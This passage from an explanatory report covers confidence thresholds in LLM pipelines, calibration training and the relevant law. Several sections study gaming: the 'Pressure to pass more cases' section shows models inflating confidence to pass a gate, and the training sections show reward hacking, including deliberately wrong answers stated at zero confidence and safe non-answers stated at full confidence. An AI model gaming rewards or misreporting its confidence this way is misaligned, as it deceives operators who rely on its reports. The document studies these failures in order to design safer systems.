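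Zhang and Yang choose the repair according to how the scores have changed. If all the scores have moved up or down together, recalibration is enough. If the cases have changed order, recalibration can't restore the original order, so the pipeline has to score them again. If the scores have collapsed onto one value, the new model shouldn't go live. To tell these faults apart, they suggest making about 200 calls on cases of known quality before switching models.

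*RADE* (2026) proposes a check that needs no labels. The shop runs a fixed set of stored requests through the old and new versions and counts how many change outcome, for example from payment to review. If 60 of 1,000 change, someone reads those 60. A change isn't necessarily a mistake, and the check misses any error that doesn't change the outcome type, such as paying $400 where the old version paid $40. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal, including confidence, that reliably identified which of the new model's answers had got worse.

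Developers can cause the same problem themselves by editing the prompt. In the science-question experiments, Qwen3-4B's threshold still worked with a more formally worded prompt, giving an error rate of 7.8%. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the same threshold gave an error rate of 20.3%, twice the limit. Setting a new threshold on a few hundred fresh labels lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the gate then accepted 36% of questions instead of 67%.

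A gate can fail partly because confidence depends on the surrounding text as well as the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* reports an average token-probability score of 0.15 for answers placed after a bare question, and 0.73 for the same answers placed after the prompt that had produced them. The ranking of the answers also changed, and AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. Stated confidence varies with context too. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), the same partial reasoning got a lower stated confidence, on average, under the baseline prompt than in other contexts. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that confidence depends more on how the reasoning is phrased than on how accurate it is. People can also craft inputs that alter a model's stated confidence.

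A change to the prompt, output format or model version should count as a new gate. The shop can pin the model version where the provider allows it, keep the threshold in the same file as the prompt, and have the code send everything to review if either changes without a new audit.

### A threshold on a crowded number

Models give a few round numbers so often that a small change to a gate's threshold can change the outcome for a large share of answers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. In every model, the three most common values covered at least 78% of the answers. GPT-5.2 gave exactly 95 on 42% of questions and was right on 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% and was right on 79% of those.

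If the refund model behaved like GPT-5.2, raising the threshold from 95 to 96 would send about 4,200 more of the day's 10,000 requests to review, at a cost of $8,400. The same thing would happen if someone typed "greater than 95" instead of "at least 95", or if an update moved the confidence score the model gives most often from 95 to 94, with no change to the code.

An operator may not be able to choose a better threshold, because stated confidence can have too few distinct levels. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) counted the levels at which an operator could set a gate and found between 1 and 13 across 25 combinations of model and dataset. Recalibration can't add levels. Asking ten narrower questions and combining the answers gave up to 282 levels, but it takes ten calls per case and sometimes made the ranking worse for models that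 were already strong.

Dai and Wang found that a confidence scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than one from 0 to 100. Changing the scale is easy to try, but the threshold then has to be set again. Whichever scale the shop uses, it should plot how many requests get each value before it moves the threshold.

### Pressure to pass more cases

A gate can also fail because people optimize the pipeline for the wrong measure. Suppose a developer tries ten equally accurate prompts and keeps the one that automates the most refunds. That will be the prompt that produces the highest confidence scores, so a given score is now weaker evidence that the answer is right, even though the threshold hasn't changed. A retry loop that stops when confidence reaches 90 similarly selects for high confidence within a single request.

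*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows how small a reward can make it worthwhile for a model to overstate its confidence. The model loses points equal to the squared gap between its stated confidence and its true chance of being right, and gains a bonus for passing the gate. If its true chance is 0.80 and the threshold is 0.90, overstating by 0.10 loses it 0.10² = 0.01 points, so any bonus above 0.01 makes overstating worthwhile. The best false report is exactly 0.90, because going higher loses more points and gains nothing. A model whose true chance is 0.50 would need a bonus above 0.16.

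Their experiment produced the predicted pile-up. They sampled up to 32 answers per task from Qwen2.5-7B and kept whichever scored best. With no bonus for passing, selecting this way halved the Brier score, so calibration improved. With the largest bonus, the Brier score was 41% worse than with no bonus. On tasks where the model's true accuracy was below the threshold of 0.7, the share of reported confidences between 0.7 and 0.8 rose by 47 percentage points.

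This experiment involved no training, the selection rule had access to the right answers, and the confidence came from token probabilities because the model's stated numbers were unusable. It therefore shows how selection affects the reports that survive, and a developer choosing among prompts is also selecting. It does not measure how far training pushes a model the same way, though two papers report odd cases. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small model trained on one confidence reward stopped offering educated guesses, and its confidence settled mostly at 70. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a diagnostic score for legal answers rose to about 0.99 during training while nearly all the answers were wrong.

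An unusual number of cases just above the threshold is a warning sign, but models that often report round numbers also produce such clusters. If the cluster moves when the shop moves the threshold, that is much stronger evidence of a problem. Lovén and colleagues recommend separating the confidence report from the decision, so that whatever reports the confidence gains nothing when a case passes. The reporter must still have as much information about the case as the model that made the decision, which is a demanding condition. The developer with ten prompts has a simpler option, which is to compare them by how many refunds each can automate at the same audited error rate.

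### How laboratories release results unread

Clinical laboratories have faced a similar problem for years, because many of them release test results without a person reading them first. They call this autoverification. *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* describes a system with 25,487 rules that issues about 80,000 reports a day automatically.

A smaller system is easier to analyze. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* lists the 359 rules that Zhongshan Hospital originally used for 60 blood tests and related measures. A report goes out automatically only if it breaks none of them. The last column gives possible equivalents for refunds.

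| Type of rule | Rules | What it checks | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical range | 120 | the instrument can measure a value like this | the shop has audited this kind of request |
| Instrument alarm | 107 | the instrument reported no problem | the reply is readable and lists no obstacles |
| Limit check | 60 | the value is within set limits | the refund is no more than the price paid |
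| Delta check | 60 | the value fits the patient's earlier results | the claim fits the customer's history |
| Critical value | 8 | the value isn't dangerously high or low | the sum is below a fixed maximum |
| Logic check | 4 | related tests agree with each other | the delivery date is after the order date |

Stated confidence most resembles the instrument alarm, since both come from the system that produced the result. In the laboratory, a result with no alarm still has to pass every other rule, and those rules can catch faults that the instrument cannot report. *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* lists samples in the wrong tube and mix-ups between samples among the errors laboratories face, and an instrument can measure a mixed-up sample accurately without raising an alarm.

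The College of American Pathologists and the 2012 edition of ISO 15189, an international standard for medical laboratories, also require laboratories to test the rules before using them. The Croatian Society of Medical Biochemistry and Laboratory Medicine recommends in its *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* that the laboratory define its criteria in advance, including the share of results it expects to release automatically, and check every rule without releasing any patient's result. If any criterion is not met, autoverification stops.

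A refund pipeline can do almost exactly the same. For a few weeks, the gate records what it would have paid while people decide every case. Their decisions also label all the cases, including those the gate would have accepted, so the selective-labels problem doesn't arise during that period. After that, the random audit provides labels for accepted cases.

The rules themselves carry over less well. Blood tests produce numbers with known limits, and many patients have earlier results for comparison. A refund has an order record and a price, which allow several useful checks, but simple code can test little in a summary of a legal contract. Rules also miss errors that look normal. A wrong delivery date that falls inside the 30-day window passes every check in the table, so only an audit against the courier's records would find it.

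### Who is responsible for the decision?

If one company's model produces the number and another company's code acts on it, either could say the other made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay, and banks use the number to decide on loans. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Clearly, SCHUFA's score was automated and refusing credit is significant. The dispute was over whether producing a score counts as a decision (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

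The Court held that producing a score counts as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's reasoning that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", and that treating the score as mere preparation would have left a gap in people's protection. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court also interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

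SCHUFA's number was about a person, while the refund model's stated confidence of 0.96 is about its own answer, and a $40 refund is unlikely to count as a significant effect. But if a supplier's model returns "refuse the loan, 0.97" and a lender's code follows every answer above 0.95, the lender draws strongly on the supplier's output. By the Court's reasoning, the supplier may then be making an automated decision too.

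On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

The safeguards apply to significant decisions made with no "meaningful human involvement". The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), interprets that phrase in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). A commentary published by Chambers says a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Organisations don't apply this consistently, according to the ICO's draft impact assessment, published in May 2026.

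In a lending pipeline with a confidence gate, the accepted cases would be solely automated decisions, and the escalated ones would not be, provided that the reviewer really decides them. Auditing a decision after it has taken effect doesn't change its status, because the auditor can no longer influence it. If a long queue leads reviewers to approve whatever the model proposed, the escalated cases may also count as solely automated.

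## How are models trained to state calibrated confidence?

The remedies described so far leave the model unchanged, but anyone who can train it can also change its stated confidence. Most recent methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### Why ordinary training favours guessing

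Training usually scores a correct answer 1 and anything else 0. If a refund model can't determine whether an order is inside the 30-day window, a guess might still be right 30% of the time. Guessing then scores 0.3 on average and abstaining scores 0, so the model should always guess. Stated confidence doesn't affect the score. A wrong answer gets 0 whether the model states 99 or 10, so training doesn't reward it for reporting doubt.

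In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA questions. The model's accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but its AUROC was 0.50, and nearly all its confidence values were between 90 and 100. On six other question sets, its accuracy hardly changed and its ECE worsened from 0.40 to 0.46.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a stated probability against what happened. It is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The best-known example is the Brier score, from Glenn Brier's 1950 paper on checking weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better.

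If the answer's true chance of being right is q, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The model's report doesn't affect the last term, so the model does best by stating p = q, which makes the first term zero.

Squaring the gap matters because the unsquared gap would give an expected score of q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which is a straight line in p. The best report would then always be at one end of the scale, so a model that was 60% sure would score best by reporting 100%.

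### One reward for every threshold

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, connect the Brier score to gates. Their argument starts with a single threshold, t. Up to a change of scale, a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one costs t, and abstaining earns 0. An answer with a chance q of being right then earns

q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t = q − t

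on average, so acting pays when q is above t. This is Chow's rule again.

Now suppose the model doesn't know the threshold. It states p, and the code acts if p is at least t. To find the average reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1, we only need to add up the thresholds from 0 to p, because at the others the code abstains and earns nothing:

- If the answer is right, the reward is ∫₀ᵖ (1 − t) dt = p − p²/2.
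- If the answer is wrong, the reward is ∫₀ᵖ (−t) dt = −p²/2.

The expected reward is therefore

q(p − p²/2) − (1 − q)p²/2 = qp − p²/2.

If an answer has probability q of being right and the model states confidence p, the expected score is qp − p²/2. Its slope in p is q − p, so the score rises until p reaches q and then falls, which makes the true probability the best report. Overstating gets the answer through gates where acting on it loses on average, and understating blocks it at gates where acting on it would gain on average. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, stating 0.80 scores 0.32 on average, while stating 0.60 or 1.00 scores 0.30.

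Doubling the reward doesn't change which report is best. A right answer then earns 2p − p², which equals 1 − (1 − p)², and a wrong one earns −p². Both are

y − (y − p)²,

or correctness minus squared error. Damani and colleagues had already trained models with this reward, under the name RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). A model trained on it is in effect trained for every threshold at once, so in principle a gate at 0.60 and a gate at 0.96 can use the same number.

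The average can give some thresholds more weight than others. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proves that honest reports remain best under any smooth weighting that gives every threshold some weight, so a developer could favour the thresholds that a particular consumer uses. The paper credits related results to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and Schervish (1989).

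This reward also increases with discrimination, which is how well the model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If an answer has a probability q of being right and the model states q as its confidence, the average reward is q². A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% therefore averages 0.81 per question. With the same accuracy, it would average 0.90 if it stated 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one.

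A more direct approach is to put a threshold in each training prompt and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. Wu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, and it failed. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and too often even at a threshold of zero, where a wrong guess carries no penalty. In their main method, the model states its confidence as a number, which is compared with the threshold afterwards, as in the refund desk's code.

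### Can a model gain by answering wrongly?

If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only this reward, its accuracy fell to zero.

Adding the correctness term removes the incentive to give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. That answer still earns 0, but a model that tries to answer correctly and states its true chance of being right, q, has an expected reward of q², which is never below 0 and rises with q. Damani and colleagues prove that the answer most likely to be right always has the highest expected reward.

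The proof depends on the relative weights of the correctness and squared-error terms. If the squared error is weighted by k, an honest attempt with probability q of being right has an expected reward of q − kq(1 − q). With k = 2 this is q(2q − 1), which is negative when q is below 0.5, so the model would earn more on such questions by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty for confident errors has no limit. Adding it to the correctness term at full weight makes deliberate failure the better strategy whenever q is below about 0.65.

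*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* tested these predictions on three small models. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B. The harder questions in the HotpotQA columns lacked some of the passages needed to answer them.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
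| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the reward penalized the model by twice the squared error, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones. On DeepMath, it stopped answering any questions correctly. The same reward did almost no harm on BigMath, so a developer who tested it only there would have missed the problem. Overall accuracy can also rise during training while the model learns to give wrong answers to the hardest questions.

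As the proof predicts, training with the RLCR reward in the second row gave accuracy close to that of correctness-only training. The largest drop in accuracy on either dataset was about two percentage points, on DeepMath.

### Does the number become more useful to a gate?

For their main test, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, many with relevant passages removed. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what could be wrong, then its confidence.

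| | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six other sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate grader | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Discrimination improved along with calibration, at a cost of less than one point of accuracy, and nearly all of the gain in AUROC carried over to the new questions. The separate grader, a second 7-billion-parameter model, did almost as well on HotpotQA but lost much of its advantage elsewhere. An ECE of 0.21 is still too high for a shop to use the numbers directly in a cost calculation on a new task. (On HotpotQA, the average token probability of the correctness-only model's answers had a slightly higher AUROC than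 RLCR's stated confidence, 0.72, but it fell to 0.60 on the other sets.)

Nobody would read the written analysis in a pipeline. Without it, the trained model used 113 tokens per HotpotQA question instead of 249, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write the same analysis barely helped, and its ECE was still 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, so a developer could drop the analysis to save money.

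Wu and colleagues used the same reward to train Qwen3-4B on mathematics. On 100 very hard competition-style problems, its AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.79 after correctness-only training, and its accuracy was slightly higher (39.5% against 36.1%). On SimpleQA's factual questions, which were very different from its training data, its AUROC was 0.70, up from 0.56 before training. But it answered only 5.8% of these questions correctly, and a smoothed version of ECE was 0.46, so its stated confidence probably averaged around 50%. Training had improved how the model ranked its answers on the new task, but its stated confidence was still far too high, so a gate would need a new threshold there.

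They also tried taking confidence from the critic, a second network in their training algorithm that learns to predict the reward. On SimpleQA, the critic was less well calibrated than the model's stated numbers but had a higher AUROC, at 0.73. The critic might therefore have been the better choice for a gate with its own audited threshold, though only someone who runs the model can use it.

### A less favourable repeat

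Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ran RLCR again on mathematics problems, with different results for different models:

| Model and training | Mathematics: accuracy | AUROC | New tasks: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness only | 56.9% | 0.45 | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.58 | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Distilled Llama 8B, correctness only | 59.5% | 0.51 | 40.5% | 0.52 | 0.53 |
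| Distilled Llama 8B, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.80 | 42.1% | 0.64 | 0.28 |

On new tasks, Qwen became much better calibrated, but its stated confidence still barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Llama's AUROC rose far more, but its accuracy in mathematics fell by more than seven points. Lee and Lee were comparing RLCR with their own method, so they may have tuned RLCR less carefully than its inventors did. Still, their results give developers a reason not to assume that RLCR preserves accuracy.

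Their method also asks for the model's confidence in its reasoning. It penalises a gap between the two confidence scores when the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, reaching 56.5% for Qwen and 56.7% for Llama, but did not change AUROC on new tasks.

The extra penalties also mean that a model no longer scores best by reporting its true chance of being right. If they counted as much as the squared error, the best-scoring report for an answer with an 80% chance of being right would be about 69%. That may explain some of the reduction in overconfidence. The best-scoring reports would still rise with the chance of being right, so ordinary recalibration could correct them.

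### Training only the confidence tokens

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains the probabilities that the model gives to the possible confidence values, whereas reinforcement learning has to score whole answers. The model answers a question, and a grader marks the answer right or wrong. The training loss is the average Brier score of the possible values, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the answer is wrong and the model gave a 70% chance to "90" and a 30% chance to "20", the loss is 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.579, and training shifts probability towards "20". Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when all the probability is on the value closest to the true chance of being right.

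Training three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions took about four minutes on four graphics processors. Each table cell gives the figures before and after training.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, HotpotQA | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.52 → 0.79 |
| AUROC, four other sets | 0.57 → 0.66 | 0.60 → 0.68 | 0.52 → 0.65 |
| ECE, HotpotQA | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.68 → 0.10 |
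| ECE, four other sets | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.38 → 0.21 |
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 36.2% → 33.2% | 29.0% → 28.6% | 31.6% → 30.4% |
| Accuracy, four other sets | 65.6% → 63.6% | 63.7% → 63.0% | 59.5% → 59.1% |

Discrimination improved on new questions for all three models, though not on every set. Ministral's AUROC on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed at about 0.51. Accuracy usually fell a little, but on StrategyQA by three to six points in every model. The loss scores only the confidence value, but training changes weights that the model also uses to answer.

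The researchers also measured accuracy in a cascade, which is more relevant to an operator than any calibration figure. They sent the trained Llama model's 100 to 400 least confident answers to GPT-4o. For the same number of escalations, the cascade's accuracy was up to 9.3% higher on HotpotQA and up to 5.5% higher on TruthfulQA than with the untrained model's confidence.

### Predicting the outcome of a whole task

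The methods above train confidence in a single answer, but the chance of an error grows with each step an agent takes, as it did across the refund desk's three gates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state, at every step, its confidence that the whole task would succeed. The model attempted each task six times, and each attempt's final result was the label for all its steps.

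The main test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Across four versions of the reward, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. But only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the model's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Hathidara points out that much of the drop in ECE therefore came from the model lowering its confidence to match its low success rate.

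Discrimination improved less. AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. It reached 0.71 in a control that rewarded only task success and the correct output format. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 49% belonged to successful attempts before training and between 56% and 66% did afterwards. The agent completed about as many tasks as before.

Nearly all of this gain came from recognising which tasks were hard. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, AUROC showed no clear change, but it improved over the first few steps in TextWorld, a collection of text adventure games. Such a number could help a pipeline decide at the start which requests to escalate, but it would help little in choosing the best of several attempts at one request.

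Results looked stronger on recorded runs, where AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld and from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld, but a predictor that used only the step number and output length did better, reaching 0.79 and 0.86. Long runs usually fail, and counting steps doesn't require a trained model. Hathidara trained a separate model for each environment and tested it on new tasks of the same kind, so the results don't show whether the skill would carry over from household chores to a different kind of task, such as handling refunds.

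### Choosing answers it can be sure of

A model trained for both accuracy and confidence might learn to prefer work that it can check. Suppose it has time for only one of two methods on a mathematics problem. The first is right 60% of the time, and the model can't tell when. The second is right 55% of the time, but the model can check the result by substituting it back into the equation. If the reward is correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence, a model that reports its confidence honestly would average 0.6² = 0.36 with the first method and 0.55 with the second, whereas training on correctness alone would favour the first.

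Damani and colleagues' proof doesn't exclude this, because it compares answers with fixed chances of being right, whereas here the choice of method also changes how much information the model has. None of the experiments tests for it. It could have contributed to the accuracy losses that Lee and Lee found, as could many other things.

The second method is usually the better choice for a gate because it scores higher, on the same reward scale as before, at every threshold above about 0.11. But a consumer that uses every answer regardless of confidence would get five more wrong answers per hundred with this method.

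A model can also score well by giving answers that are safe but not useful. If the shop's grader counts "a person should look at this" as correct, the refund model can give that answer every time with a confidence of 100 and get full marks. Most of the experiments used questions with short, definite answers, which give a model little opportunity to do this, but refund requests don't always have such answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* leaves open whether a model that lacks information should say so with full confidence or guess with very low confidence.

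The grader's mistakes cause a similar problem, because the model learns to predict whether the grader will accept its answer. If the shop trains on the verdicts of tired reviewers who approve almost everything, the model will learn to state high confidence in refunds it shouldn't pay.

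## Should confidence be trained for machines or for people?

The rewards in the last section score a model's stated confidence the same way whether code or a person will use it. But code and people use it differently. Suppose the refund model states 0.97 for one request and 0.95 for another. With a threshold of 0.96, the code pays the first and sends the second to review, while a person would probably treat the two as equally safe. It may therefore make sense to train a model's confidence for either code or people, or to train a separate signal for each.

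### What each consumer needs

An automated rule needs confidence scores that make fine distinctions near its threshold and keep their meaning when the format of a request changes. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, tested how well decision models such as JEV meet these needs. On simulated workflow decisions, swapping the "yes" and "no" labels on the two descriptions changed 50.5% of JEV's answers. Kev-9B, an open decision model, comes with a temperature correction fitted on questions with few options. On questions with 150 options, that correction raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.051 to 0.377. An automated gate would have kept applying its old threshold to the distorted scores.

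People seem to need less precision than machines do. In a preliminary study in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), 181 people took a multiple-choice exam while seeing a small model's answers and confidence scores. They used the relative size of the scores to decide whether to follow the model. If people generally read confidence this way, a few well-separated levels would serve them nearly as well as a hundred.

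People also benefit from confidence stated in words. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes using language and speech to express uncertainty as "more than mere numbers". A refund reviewer who reads "Probably inside the 30-day window, but the record has no delivery date" knows to check the delivery date, which they couldn't learn from a score of 0.70.

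Even a correct number can mislead a person. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports that models' uncertainty generally has only a weak to moderate correlation with people's. A reviewer who expects the model to hesitate wherever a colleague would will sometimes be wrong. (The paper adds that the difference could help, because each side might cover for the other's weaknesses.)

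Calibrated numbers may not be the best ones to show people. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people did better with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice. One possible reason is that people discount what a machine tells them. If reviewers treat a stated 1.00 as 0.90, the model has to state 1.00 to get them to act on a 0.90 chance. But the refund code would use the 1.00 as stated. It would pay these requests without review, even though one in ten is wrong and the expected loss of $5 per request exceeds the $2 cost of a review.

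### One honest number for every consumer

The case for a single number relies on a theorem about swap regret, which is what a consumer could have gained, in hindsight, by replacing one action with another every time it chose the first.

Suppose the refund code handles 1,000 requests. It pays 800, of which 48 are wrong, and loses $2,400. Sending all 800 to a perfect reviewer would have cost $1,600, so that swap would have saved $800. The code sends the other 200 to review for $400. Only six of those are wrong, so paying all 200 would have cost $300 and saved $100. The total swap regret is $900, or 90 cents a request. Each swap must apply to the whole group, so the calculation can't send only the 48 wrong refunds to review.

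Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, write the average gain from a swap rule φ over T decisions as

(1/T) Σ [u(φ(aₜ), yₜ) − u(aₜ, yₜ)],

where aₜ is the action taken, yₜ is the outcome and u is the payoff. The swap regret is the largest gain that any φ can produce.

A forecast is perfectly calibrated if and only if it leaves no swap regret for any consumer who trusts it by taking the action that would be best if the stated probability were true. Hu and Wu credit this theorem to Foster and Vohra in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024).

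If decisions stated at 0.97 are right 97% of the time, the code has already chosen the action with the lower expected loss for that group, and the same is true at every other number. Since swapping actions can't help with any single group, it can't help with several groups together. Conversely, if answers stated at 0.90 are right only 70% of the time, we can always construct a consumer that loses by trusting them, for example one that takes a different action at every number.

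This means that a model's developer doesn't have to know how bad each kind of mistake is for the model's consumers. The guarantee protects consumers from being misled, but it doesn't ensure that the stated confidence is useful, since even a model that always states its average accuracy leaves no swap regret. It also requires consumers to see the same mix of cases that the confidence was calibrated on. If one team handles only late returns, a number calibrated over all refunds may mislead it.

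A third limit is inconsistency across related questions. Matta, Naphade and Zou report in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that widely used confidence estimates can look well calibrated and still be incoherent. For example, a model might state a 70% chance that an order is inside the return window, but a 60% chance that it is outside when asked the opposite question. Two gates that each used one of these answers could then take contradictory actions on the same order.

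### The cost of imperfect calibration

No real model is perfectly calibrated, so a developer needs to know how much the remaining error can reduce a consumer's payoff. Hu and Wu propose the Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) to measure this. They calculate how much a consumer's payoff would rise if each stated probability matched the true frequency. The CDL is the largest such gain over all possible consumers whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

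ECE can greatly overstate the loss to a particular consumer. In one of their examples, a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half the days and a 60% chance on the other half. It rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, so the ECE is 0.20. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts wouldn't change any decision.

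Hu and Wu note that CDL is at most twice the ECE, so a low ECE limits the loss for every consumer, though the limit is loose. RLCR reached an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA, which limits the loss to 6% of the gap between the best and worst payoffs. If a mistake costs $50, that is up to $3 a request, more than a review costs.

Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* why nobody can reliably estimate CDL from a sample. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives every answer a slightly different probability, such as 0.5731 or 0.5732. Each probability then appears only once in the audit, next to a single right or wrong answer. With hindsight, a consumer could have matched its action to each outcome, so the model seems to cause large regret however many cases the audit includes.

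One proposed remedy is for the program that uses the confidence values to round them before acting. Each rounded value then covers many audited cases, so the audit can test whether it matches the outcomes. With a simple version of this method, the best number of rounded values grows roughly as the cube root of the sample size, which suggests about ten values for 1,000 audited decisions. Bairaktari and colleagues introduce a measure that needs fewer cases for the same precision.

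Finely graded confidence numbers make it easier to set a rule's threshold, but they are also the hardest to certify for every possible consumer. Token-probability confidence has this problem, while ordinary stated confidence mostly avoids it because it takes only a dozen or so distinct values.

### Accuracy where it affects a choice

If perfect calibration is out of reach, it may be better to ask for accuracy only where it affects an action. This is the idea behind decision calibration, which *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (Lu, Roth and Shi, 2025) defines in terms of the action a consumer takes. Ordinary calibration groups cases by their stated probability, while decision calibration groups them by the action they led to and requires the average stated probability in each group to match the actual frequency.

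For the refund gate, decision calibration means checking two averages, one for the requests it pays and one for the requests it sends to review. The reduction in checks is much larger when there are many options. Suppose a model routes requests among ten departments and gives each department a probability in steps of 0.1. There are 92,378 possible forecasts, and full calibration would have to hold for each of them. Decision calibration needs only ten groups, because the router takes only ten actions.

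Passing this test is enough to rule out swap regret, but the consumer may still earn less than it would with corrected forecasts. In the rain example, suppose that acting on a forecast earns q − t on average, where q is the true chance of rain and t is the consumer's threshold. A consumer with a threshold of 0.30 acts every day. The average forecast is 50% and it rains on 50% of days, so the forecasts pass. The consumer earns 0.20 a day and would earn nothing by never acting, so it has no swap regret. With corrected forecasts, it would act only on the second group and earn 0.25 a day.

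The same idea can guide evaluation. *BAS* (2026) scores confidence by the decisions it supports, which can change how prompts rank. Suppose one refund prompt states 0.80 for decisions that are right 90% of the time, and another states 0.97 for decisions that are right 94% of the time. The first has the larger calibration error, but the code correctly sends its requests to review. The second loses the shop a dollar on each request, because the code skips a $2 review when the expected loss is $3.

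Roth and Shi show that a forecaster can protect consumers without knowing how much each error would harm them. When the forecast is a single probability, the values that lead a consumer to take a given action always form an unbroken range, such as 0.96 and above. A forecaster that is accurate on average over every such range therefore protects all consumers at once. This is easier to achieve than full calibration, because errors at neighbouring values can cancel within a range. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their method limits total swap regret over 10,000 forecasts to the order of 100 (the square root of 10,000), while the best guarantee then available from calibration was on the order of 460.

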